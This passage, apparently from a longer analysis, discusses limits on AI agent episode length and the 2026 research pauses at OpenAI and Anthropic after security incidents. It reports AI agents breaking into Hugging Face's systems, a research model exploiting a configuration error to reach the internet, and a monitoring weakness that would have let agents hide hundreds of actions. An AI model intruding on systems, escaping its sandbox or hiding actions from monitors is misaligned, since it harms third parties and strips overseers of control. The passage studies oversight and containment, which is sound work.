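Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between government and industry that outsiders can verify. A limit adopted by one company is the first kind, but most of its effect on the race would depend on the second.

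Outsiders would have some trouble verifying a limit on episode length, because the companies hold the settings and logs. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot in 2026, and reviewers with similar access could presumably check how long sessions last. Checking that nobody uses detailed notes to link short episodes together would be harder.

### The pauses of 2026

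OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their own use of AI in research during 2026, after security problems. The restrictions stopped some work altogether, or allowed it only in better-protected environments. None of them limited the length of episodes, so they provide no evidence about handovers, but they do provide evidence of what happens to safety work when a company quickly applies a broad restriction.

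OpenAI's pause in access to its long-running model came closest to a limit on run length. When OpenAI restored limited access, it trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop the session and alert the user. It didn't shorten the runs, so it evidently thought they were worth keeping and that it could supervise them.

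In July, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI imposed a much broader restriction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Nearly all experimental work by AI assistants requires executing code, so this must have affected safety and capabilities research alike. An assistant that only read and wrote arguments could in principle have continued, so the restriction probably hindered conceptual alignment work least, although a limit on episode length might hinder that work most.

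OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. In mid-August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new, more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. So a large company has given safety research priority under a restriction, at least in the order in which work restarted. Exempting safety work from a permanent rule would be harder.

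OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures for either field. It did estimate that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. If computing power limits the assistants, that reduces their work about as much as losing 20 minutes of every two-hour episode to handovers. In the model above, a loss of that size lowers the speed-up only from 3.57 to 3.38. A developer choosing between close monitoring and short episodes should therefore worry less about these overheads than about which jobs each method makes impossible.

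Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. These evaluations are safety work by most definitions, and Anthropic paused them because the incidents had happened during them. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review.

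From April, Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. The simple model leaves out such moves because it holds the number of people in each field fixed. If a limit made capabilities teams less productive, a company could move people over from safety research to compensate, or it could move people into safeguards and security, as Anthropic did. That choice might matter more than the difference in how much AI help each field lost.

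OpenAI imposed another broad pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This one covered evaluation as well as training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, with no internet access during training. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Some safety work therefore used AI heavily while other evaluations were stopped.

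These restrictions lasted weeks, and a short-episode limit meant to prevent scheming would have to last for years. The companies also lifted most of them once they had better containment and monitoring, which suggests that they would rather supervise long runs than forbid them. However, the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in that supervision that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.
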